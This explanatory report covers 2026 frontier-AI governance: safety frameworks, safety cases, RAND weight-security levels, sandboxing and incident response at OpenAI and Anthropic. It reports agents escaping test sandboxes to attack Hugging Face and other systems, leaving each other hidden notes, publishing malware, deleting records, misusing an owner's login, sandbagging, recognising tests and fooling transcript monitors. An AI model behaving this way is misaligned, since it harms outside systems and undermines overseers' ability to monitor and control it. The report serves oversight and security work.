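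OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasons, and employees may ask for a summary. It promises public disclosure only for major deployments, so there may be no public record of a model that never leaves the company. By November the company had added earlier checks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment and another before it goes to outside users. But it says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions, without specifying when it must.

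### What Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise

Anthropic once pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training powerful models if their abilities outgrew its capacity to keep them safe (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge and rebuilt the policy around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

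The reasoning is that a developer that stops alone falls behind without making its rivals' models any safer. This argument has some merit, particularly if the developer that stops is the more careful one. But Anthropic and OpenAI are close competitors, so a condition that requires a significant lead may seldom apply. Each can also cite the other as its reason for continuing.

OpenAI also has a rival clause. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical ability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that ability. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival. These conditions are stricter than a test of who is ahead, because a rival must actually have released such a model. Standards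 could still fall step by step if several companies used similar clauses in turn.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version, the company committed to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that reaches a relevant level. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it extended the review to large-scale internal use, so the review can also cover a model that is never released.

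### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has three main parts: claims about the system, evidence, and arguments that explain why the evidence supports the claims. Feakins, Habli and Morgan explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 and that aviation, car making and other industries have since taken it up.

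Suppose a developer wants its engineers to use a held-back model to write software. The main claim might be that the model will not damage outside computers while doing this work. The supporting argument might be that the model rarely tries to, that network barriers stop it when it does, and that monitors catch anything the barriers miss. The evidence would include tests that bait the model to misbehave, testers' attempts to break through the barriers, and the monitors' success rate. Writing out the argument makes its weak points easier to find. If the model can hide its intentions from the monitors, the last part of the argument fails. If one flaw could disable both the barriers and the monitors, the developer has fewer independent protections than it thought.

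Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, argue that AI developers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design, and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly write theirs after the model exists, and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests have not found a serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe mainly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it is only one of many checks. For AI, such design decisions might include changing the training data so that the model learns less about biological weapons.

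Feakins and colleagues also find faults in how people build the arguments. One template for showing that a model lacks dangerous cyber ability claims that the model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim. The danger is that a safety case becomes what safety engineers call paper safety, a document that approves a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, goes further and thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a proper safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

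Aerospace engineers can usually explain why a part will hold, while AI developers train a model and then have to find out what it has learned. An AI safety case will therefore probably depend more on testing than an aviation one does. This makes it weaker, and people who rely on it should know that.

OpenAI partly accepts this. In guidelines of 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company proposed requiring structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because new abilities emerge unpredictably as models grow. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main recommendations:

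- Clean the training tasks, and penalise models that cheat on them.
- Track how often models recognise that they are being tested, and set levels at which work must stop.
- Have models attack the systems meant to contain them, then close the gaps they find.
- Keep records of the agents' activity that nobody can alter afterwards.
- Monitor runs live, with alerts to a person on call and automatic pauses.

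These guidelines address part of the criticism, since they apply while the model is still being trained. But they cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to dividing safety cases by stage in this way, because training decisions affect what is safe later.

By November OpenAI was requiring documents it called safety cases. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must link to an approved safety case, so work can depend on the document. Six weeks earlier, though, OpenAI had described real safety cases as a distant goal, so the documents it now approves probably fall short of what a nuclear regulator would recognise as a safety case.

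### Three decisions in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI reached different outcomes for three models, and did not always get there by way of a threshold.

| Step | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raised concern | Skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | Working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system | Not reliable enough at staying within its authorised scope or at telling users what it had done |
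| Threshold | Anthropic does not use OpenAI's High and Critical ratings | Critical not ruled out on 7 August, confirmed on 1 September | A standard of behaviour decided the matter, not a threshold of ability |
| Safeguards | Anthropic limited who could use it | OpenAI judged them sufficient after delaying parts of development | OpenAI judged that the model did not meet its standards |
| Stage chosen | Internal use from 24 February, then selected outsiders through Project Glasswing, a programme for cyber defence | Broad release from 3 September, with advanced cyber work limited to testers | No public release; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November |
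| Who decided | Anthropic | OpenAI's leadership, under its framework | OpenAI |
| Public record | Anthropic's documents, from which Delaney and colleagues worked out the date of first internal use | Posts on the rating, the safeguards and the remaining risks | A short explanation |

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits the published framework least well. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said that the model was not as good as it wanted at staying within its authorised scope and at telling users what kind of work it had done. OpenAI held the model back because of how it tended to behave. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had already passed the Critical capability threshold and gone on sale. Capability thresholds cover only what a model can do, so a policy built on them alone would have had no obvious place for this decision,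 which is a good reason to add standards of behaviour to such policies.

Mythos Preview also shows that a company can hold back a model without promising to pause training. Anthropic withheld it from the public less than two months after dropping its pledge. Restricting release reduces sales but lets research continue, so a competitive company can keep that commitment much more easily than a promise to pause.

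### Danger found after use has begun

Testing before release comes too late if staff are already using the model. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it in April. OpenAI was already working with Astra when it concluded that the model might be Critical, so it had internal activities to pause.

In a post on models that work for long periods on their own, OpenAI describes misaligned actions found during internal deployment. The company added new safeguards and replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be minor. In one missed case, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared, logged in to other machines under its owner's name, and tried and failed to get into other employees' machines. Such replays show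 that a developer has learned from a known failure, but they reveal little about failures nobody has seen yet.

The problem comes partly from when companies test their models. OpenAI's framework requires a full set of tests before deployment, but it requires earlier testing of a partly trained copy only if forecasts suggest a severe risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal duties, covers internal deployment only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. With Astra, the company added an alignment test that a model must pass before staff may use it. This is an improvement, but the model will still have acted in training before it takes the test.

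### Tests the model recognises

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often engage in "metagaming", or reasoning about how a test works and what it rewards. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the difference depends partly on what the model infers the test is for. For instance, a model that infers it is in a test of hacking skill might treat a warning as part of the puzzle.

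Tests can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. In the same study, models that scored better in the tests also tended to behave better in real use, so the scores still help a developer compare models. They are less useful for estimating how often a model will misbehave, which a developer needs to know before deciding on release. Astra, too, may have left the bait alone every time because it recognised it as bait. The problem may be growing. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the newer models' safety documentation, quotes OpenAI as finding more signs that these models recognised tests than it had seen in GPT-6 Astra.

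Tests of ability have a related weakness, because a model can hide a skill more easily than it can fake one. Astra's working attacks were convincing evidence that it had reached Critical. A low score from a later model would be less convincing evidence that it lacked the ability, because Astra could underperform undetected when testers pushed it to. To account for this, OpenAI's framework lets the company assume a cautious upper limit on what a model can do. That limit has to rise as models become more capable, and the company will more often have to restrict models that might be harmless.

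### Pressure on the people who decide

The leaders who make the final decision also answer for revenue, investment and the company's position against its rivals. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public. California has sued OpenAI, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general alleging that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI has since agreed to embed evaluators from four outside organisations.

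There is also evidence that commercial interests don't always prevail. OpenAI delayed Astra, accepted slower research and estimated that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. Axios reported that this might be the first time a leading company had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra despite fierce commercial competition.

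But those delays were short. Astra went from "cannot rule out" to release in 27 days, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out less than two months after OpenAI announced it was holding back GPT-6.1. No company has yet published a decision to keep its best model from paying customers for a year while a rival sold a comparable one.

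## Protecting the model's weights from theft

Refusals, monitoring and rules about who may use a model work only on copies that the developer controls, so they don't protect against someone with a stolen copy. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls a developer's safeguards on models with public weights "effectively meaningless". The same is true of a stolen model, though the public may never learn who has it.

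A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, just as it cannot recall weights released for download. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cited press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither was nearly as capable at hacking as Mythos Preview.

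Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets, because they are stored in a large file that most people who use the model never need to read. By contrast, an engineer can remember the architecture, and much of the training data comes from public sources.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, drew on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins, and found that attackers had already used most of them against real targets. The experts scored how likely each method was to work for five classes of attacker. The study then defined five security levels, each meant to stop one class of attacker and all weaker ones.

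| Level | Attackers it should stop | What the developer adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers | Access controls and logs for the weights, multi-factor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, a record of every copy, managed encryption keys, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | A few central stores, access only through software that resists copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
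| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption during use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, very few trusted suppliers, eight independent layers |

The number of layers rises because a capable attacker will probably get past some of them. Suppose an attacker has an even chance of defeating each layer. Two layers would stop three attacks in four, and eight would stop all but one in 256. This holds only if the layers are independent. If one administrator's account controls all eight, an attacker who steals that account defeats them all. RAND also warns that strength against one kind of attack does not make up for weakness against another. For example, excellent software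 security does little to protect the weights if an old copy remains on a forgotten server.

The same intelligence agency could appear in two rows of the table. SL4 covers operations that RAND estimates the leading cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful that the most capable states treat as top priorities. To choose a level, a developer therefore has to judge both who might try to steal the model and how badly they want it. Announcing that a model is too dangerous to release probably makes them want it more.

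In 2024 RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that developing the protections it requires might take about five years. This was partly because RAND assumed a model would serve customers over the internet, and it saw no way to defend an internet-connected model against the most capable attackers. A held-back model does not need a public connection, so its developer can use protections that would make a commercial service unworkable.

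### Where the leading companies stand

Developers do not publish their RAND levels, so outsiders rely on estimates. In *Security*, a 2025 talk on protecting data centres and weights, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters could not verify it. A newsletter, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, also places the leading companies at roughly SL3.

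These estimates agree, but they may draw on the same circle of insiders, and nobody has published an assessment that others could check. If the estimates are right, the companies that hold the world's most capable hacking models can probably keep out a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make less well-funded attackers increasingly capable, so a developer that stays at the same security level could become less secure each year.

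OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists protections for the company's unreleased weights. OpenAI encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, screens staff, limits how fast anyone can draw data through the interface and hires outsiders to test its defences. These measures resemble RAND's SL3, with one or two from higher levels. The list does not include encryption during use, which RAND expects at SL4, but OpenAI says the list is incomplete.

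The known security failures have been more ordinary than an attack by a foreign state. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. The group gained use of the model but not its weights, so Anthropic could still shut it out. But the incident shows that a developer's security depends partly on other companies.

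### Fewer copies and safer chips

Every copy of the weights is another target for thieves, and a developer cannot protect a copy it has forgotten. RAND therefore recommends, as an urgent priority, moving all copies onto a small number of monitored systems.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea much further. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that consulted security staff at AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to turn on the full protections within six months of deciding they need them. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

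Under this plan, the weights stay inside "weight enclaves", small groups of machines that hold only the software needed to train, run or study the model. Each enclave is in a single building. Staff elsewhere on the company's secure network can send requests to the model but can't read the weights. This stops someone who takes over a researcher's computer from copying them directly.

Encryption protects against a thief who takes a disk or taps a cable, as long as the thief does not also get the key. But a chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them, and on an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system may be able to read them at that moment. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by keeping the decrypted weights inside a protected part of the hardware. In the design that Thiergart and colleagues want, it works as follows:

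1. When an AI chip starts, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a key that the manufacturer built in.
2. The system that stores the weights checks the signature, and sends the encrypted weights only if the chip is genuine and its software is approved.
3. The chip blocks the server it sits in from reading the relevant memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
4. The chip encrypts its results before the server can read that memory again.

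With confidential computing, an attacker who takes over the server sees only encrypted data. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for everyday use. Thiergart and colleagues found that current chips still fall short. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the server's main processor for part of their protection, and manufacturers do not promise that their chips will resist physical attacks.

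Encryption may also become easier to break over time. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies threaten the security of encryption, though US officials said the danger was neither immediate nor widespread. Intelligence services may already be collecting encrypted data to read later. If they collected encrypted weights, they might be able to read them years later, when the model would be less valuable but perhaps still dangerous.

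Even a well-protected chip will leak the weights if it runs a program designed to copy them out. Thiergart and colleagues would therefore let an enclave run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, so that an intruder or employee cannot add such a program. They would also ban programmers from writing and running code interactively inside an enclave. An attacker might still leak data by combining several approved operations, and Thiergart and colleagues found no current chip that prevents this. One remedy they propose is to approve only larger blocks of code that the developer has checked both separately and in combination.

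### Employees, visitors and suppliers

People still have to approve the code, hold the keys and repair the machines. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a serious source of risk, but SL2 does not cover them. An employee might steal weights for money or under threat, or might have taken the job to steal them.

The most direct protection is to give fewer people access to the weights, but RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how few. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a limit unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. The disagreement matters less if researchers work through an interface that lets them query the model but not copy it, because they then pose much less danger.

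Thiergart and colleagues require two people to approve any sensitive operation on the weights, even by the few who have access. The system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. This stops a lone thief or a hacker who has taken over one employee's account. It does not stop two employees who cooperate, so the US government guidance behind the draft suggests rotating the pairs. The guidance also warns that needing two people can slow the response to an emergency.

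Thiergart and colleagues also sort staff into five tiers, with deeper checks and closer monitoring for those nearest the weights. At the upper tiers, investigators interview employees and their references. Only people in the top tier may enter the most secure areas without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times.

The US guidance notes that workplace conflicts and lasting resentment often precede insider crimes, so monitoring for these signs can help. It also acknowledges that searching personnel records for them raises privacy concerns. At a company with a held-back model, a monitoring team may also struggle to distinguish an employee who objects to how executives use the model from one who is about to steal it. The company could end up removing the people most likely to report abuse.

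The model could also act as an insider. Thiergart and colleagues consider a misaligned system that tries to copy out its own weights, and they expect most defences against states to work against it too. Their draft has no measures specific to this threat, but it does keep the model's research experiments outside the enclaves, so that code it writes does not run next to the model's weights.

An attacker who alters a chip during manufacture could bypass every protection added later. Developers can inspect hardware with X-rays and electrical tests, buy only from approved manufacturers, and link their buildings through two encryption devices from different companies, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. RAND recommends that developers monitor the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners, from SL3 upwards.

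Outside data can also carry attacks. A training document might contain hidden material that makes the model sabotage research or help a thief. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate area until it passes automated screening, with people reviewing suspicious items. They admit that no existing method reliably detects sophisticated attacks of this kind, yet a developer that trains on huge amounts of outside text would depend on the screening.

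### Limiting how much data can leave

Because the weights are so large, a hardware limit on outbound data can make copying them over the network take years, even if an attacker gets past these defences and nobody notices the theft. Lampson's customer could settle for an upper bound on how much a confined program leaks, and this limit sets one for the network connection.

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and stores each in one byte, so the file is 1 TB. Suppose also that each token of output takes two bytes and that the developer limits outbound data to the model's normal daily output.

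| | Public service | Held-back model |
|---|---|---|
| Output per day | 100 billion tokens | 100 million tokens |
| Outbound limit per day | 200 GB | 0.2 GB |
| Time to send 1 TB using the whole limit | 5 days | About 14 years |
| Time to send 1 TB using 1% of the limit | 500 days | About 1,370 years |

A thief who used the whole limit would leave no room for legitimate answers, and staff would soon notice. A thief who hid the stolen data in 1% of the traffic would need more than a year to copy the weights from the public service, and over a thousand years from the held-back model. RAND reports a heated debate about such limits. Some experts thought them extremely useful and easy to work under, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The example suggests that how well a limit works depends heavily on how much output the model's users need.

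The 14-year estimate also depends on assumptions that a developer could easily break. If a thief needed only a compressed copy half the size, the time would fall to seven years. If the developer kept the model in ten enclaves, each with its own limit, an attacker inside all ten could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in under 17 months, which is another reason to keep few copies. The limit also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a disk, so the plan needs guards and inspections as well.

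The biggest problem is heavy internal use. A developer might hold back a model from customers but run thousands of copies of it to automate research. If those copies together sent out 100 billion tokens a day, the held-back model would need the same limit as the public service, and the protection would shrink to five days. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping most of that output inside the enclave. The system could pass on only the model's conclusions, without its working notes, or send out a plan for less capable models to carry out elsewhere. These methods might preserve a tight limit, but researchers would see less of the reasoning they need to check for misbehaviour.

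### Copying a model without its weights

A rival can sometimes reproduce part of a model's ability by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* that the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accuse China-based AI companies of distilling American models. Holding a model back protects well against distillation because few people can collect its answers, but the protection weakens as the developer admits more outside users.

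Research methods are harder to keep secret than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques that make AI models better or cheaper to train. It reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned a few years' worth of improvements could train a comparable model with far less computing power, without stealing any weights.

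Such a technique can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. An outbound limit barely protects it, because at 0.2 GB a day a thousand-word description would cross the boundary in about three seconds. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing the knowledge among separate teams so that few people understand the whole method. This restricts daily work more than locking up a file does, because it limits what colleagues can tell each other.

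### What strong protection costs

Ordinary security measures cost money and cause some inconvenience, but measures at SL4 and above change how a company works. A researcher who is used to trying an idea within minutes would have to wait for someone to test and sign the code before it ran in an enclave. Teams outside the enclaves could still experiment freely, but without direct access to the weights. Researchers who study a model's internal workings or retrain it to be safer need that access, so some of the delay would fall on safety research.

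Training would also become harder. Developers may want to spread a large training run across several sites, but Thiergart and colleagues would not allow direct network links between enclaves. Any transfer above the outbound limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. They suggest that sites might exchange updates by disk once a day, but call the idea speculative and accept that the rule could make some distributed training impossible. Relaxing the rule might not be safe, because they are unsure whether any long-distance link can be protected from a leading intelligence service.

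The buildings follow standards that the US government uses for rooms holding its most sensitive intelligence. Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielded to block radio signals that could reveal what the machines inside are doing. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them. Staff pass through a pair of interlocking doors and leave all wireless devices outside. A developer cannot add most of this to an ordinary data centre at short notice. Chips with the right protections also take years to develop, so the developer has to ask for them long before it knows whether its next model will need them.

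Vetting staff also limits whom a company can hire. Many AI researchers could probably find work at a competitor that lets them travel freely and talk about their work. ProtoThema notes that tighter security could slow development while companies race to build more powerful systems, which gives each company a reason to wait for the others to tighten security first.

A held-back model suits these measures better than a public one because it has fewer users and no customers expecting constant service. But if a developer mainly wants the model to speed up its own research, the measures would reduce some of that speedup. They are easiest to justify for a model that a small team uses for a limited purpose, such as finding flaws in important software.

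### Whether a company can hold off a state by itself

RAND's experts disagreed most on this question. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others claimed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND took a position between them, concluding that a developer would probably need help from the national security community to put every SL5 measure in place.

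Thiergart and colleagues plan for an operation comparable to one in which 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. A large AI company could match that budget, but it could not easily match the access to networks and equipment that a state has built up over decades, or use its own spies to learn what the attacker is planning.

A government can offer help that a company cannot buy, including classified information about foreign hackers and deeper investigations of job candidates than an employer can carry out. Companies working with the US government may also be able to use NSA-certified encryption devices and a trusted programme for making some chips. Thiergart and colleagues call their vetting scheme the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearance, but leave open whether it is good enough.

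According to ProtoThema, Anthropic called protecting the most powerful models a matter of national security that requires government and industry to work together. OpenAI instead stressed its multiple layers of protection, including AI tools. Anthropic's position is in line with RAND's, though it would also shift some of the cost and responsibility from the company to the public. Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, has since proposed a national effort to reach SL5.

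Government help would not guarantee that the weights stay secure. RAND's list of organisations that suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security includes several US intelligence agencies. A company can do a great deal alone by disconnecting a held-back model from the internet, keeping very few copies and tightly limiting outbound data, which together could make theft over a network extremely slow. It is much less able to detect a skilled spy among its staff or a chip altered at the factory, so government help would be most valuable for vetting people and checking hardware. A company that delays those two steps until a model is dangerous will probably be too late.

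RAND's analysis mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret. It warns that a company's weights will be much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services are willing to use state power against domestic organisations.

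## Isolating the running system and stopping it

Securing the weights keeps outsiders from running an unreleased model, but the developer still runs its own copy, which can do harm through anything it can reach. Confinement theory offers no way to contain every useful system, so developers also watch for escapes and prepare to stop the model. In 2026, isolation failed at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies changed their methods afterwards.

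### Limiting what a model can reach

An AI agent usually runs in two places. The model's weights sit on servers that produce its output, a process called inference. A program on another machine gives the model its task, carries out the commands it writes and sends back the results. Much of the work of isolation concerns this second machine.

Developers normally run the program in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with the files and tools for one task and little else. OpenAI now requires stronger sandboxes for any research job that runs model-written code, and for software that an attack could compromise while it processes a model's output.

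The next limit is on network access. OpenAI trains its models without live internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Anthropic's computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Blocking by default is safer than blocking known dangers because staff only have to identify the connections a job needs, rather than every connection a model might misuse.

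Developers also limit standing permissions, which an account holds even when its current task does not require them. A model that takes over an account gains all of that account's access. Anthropic therefore cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. It also made its internal services verify each other's identity before they communicate, so that a program cannot use a service merely because it is on the same network.

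These limits work best as layers. OpenAI designed its network controls so that compromising one job or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. A model that breaks out of its sandbox should still be on a machine with no route to the internet, using an account that can open only the files for its own job. Shared services weaken this arrangement because a flaw in one of them can connect jobs that are otherwise separate. OpenAI removed some shared services for that reason.

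OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape or reach the internet, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. This is useful because the testers are about as capable as the system the barriers have to hold. But a barrier that resists today's model may not resist the next one, and a model that can deliberately do badly on tests, as Astra could, might not report every weakness it finds.

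OpenAI loosens a model's isolation once staff start using it for real work. Employees can then give the model access to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, code and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese technology news report by IT之家. At that stage, the company relies more on the model's alignment, protections built into OpenAI's systems and live monitoring. The strictest isolation may therefore apply to a held-back model only at first.

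### The July break-in at Hugging Face

Isolation failed during OpenAI's July cybersecurity test, and the agents got into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not named the other four by 18 August. OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), which cites The Verge.

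OpenAI staff told a security conference on 5 August that the agents had worked together for months before the attack, leaving each other notes that employees did not know about. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that closely watching agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI answered that it had always closely monitored its highest-risk work. But its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and large reinforcement learning runs, and these agents were taking a test. A company that watches only the work it considers riskiest will miss dangers in work whose risk it has underestimated.

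OpenAI first stopped its most capable models from producing output on research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then examined each job to decide whether it could safely resume. The company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened isolation and extended monitoring. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, as were many jobs involving Astra. It moved safety and alignment research to the new environments first.

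OpenAI told reporters that the new rules were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had another reason to tighten its rules, because it had announced on 7 August that Astra might have Critical cyber ability. But the first restrictions came immediately after the break-in, so the incident affected at least their timing.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure, according to a letter to the company from US Representative Casar's office. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which isolation failed in test environments built by an outside partner and Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest happened in April, so it went unnoticed for about three months.

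One model published malware that 15 outside systems installed. Another downloaded user data in bulk from a real company and deleted records. A third broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations, but stopped after identifying them as real.

Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a test, and missed a fourth incident. That incident happened in January, and the company found it in August while collecting records for a planned independent investigation by METR. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by that screening, and found no other case as serious. The wider search is reassuring, but it relied largely on AI to find signs that an earlier AI search had missed.

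In its post of 31 August, Anthropic said it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. It had begun a company-wide security effort in April, moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and pausing most new product features. But it overlooked tests in that effort, particularly those run by outside partners. OpenAI and Anthropic had therefore both overlooked the security of tests meant to find out what a dangerous model can do.

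After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a monitor that detects attempts to break out or unexpected internet access, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic had previously done some live monitoring of high-risk tests, but had mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

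It also asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules. The test environment should have no internet access by default, and the testers should check this before every evaluation. Before the real test, they should have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. They should confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent given an impossible task may look for a solution outside the permitted area. They should also tell the model what it must not do, instead of telling it what it cannot reach, because such claims may turn out to be false.

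Anthropic resumed outside tests under these rules before METR had investigated. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* notes that OpenAI had by then published an independent METR review of the July incident. The argument for resuming is that a developer cannot learn how dangerous a model is without testing it. However, Anthropic was still revising its own account of the incidents, which was a reason to wait. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures. By September it thought the models had also behaved recklessly and misread evidence in ways that let them continue.

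Anthropic therefore looked at training as well as isolation. It deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks in which earlier models had cheated, or could have. In simulated tests, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems to get a better score. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This suggests that better training tasks would lead to fewer attempts to break out, though Anthropic does not believe cheating in training was the only cause of the incidents.

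The company also tested its monitors on the incidents. The new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, but separate monitors that read transcripts afterwards missed the most serious incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning also needs independent evidence of the effects of the model's actions, such as network records.

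### The run that did not stop

Isolation at OpenAI failed again on 20 September, when a research model in training gained limited internet access and reached an outside chatbot. This time the monitoring detected the behaviour, and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

The run should then have stopped automatically, but it continued. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. The article quotes OpenAI as saying that the failure caused "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The reported harm was far smaller than in July, but the delay is worrying because the company knew about the problem and had a person looking at it.

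OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It said it would restart "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). OpenAI itself judged whether it had met that condition. When training resumed, the models were offline.

California's lawsuit alleges many more failures, including at least 80 incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped testing environments, according to EconoTimes. The count does not measure how serious each incident was.

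### Who raises the alarm and who may halt work

OpenAI's August procedure begins with automated detectors that examine the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass possible problems to AI systems that use more compute, which review the model's actions, any available reasoning and the order of events. If these systems identify a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they send a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams.

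Those teams have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. This rule is sensible because it makes uncertainty a reason to stop. SecurityWeek describes the pause as required, but OpenAI's word was "expected", which leaves more room for the sort of confusion that arose in September.

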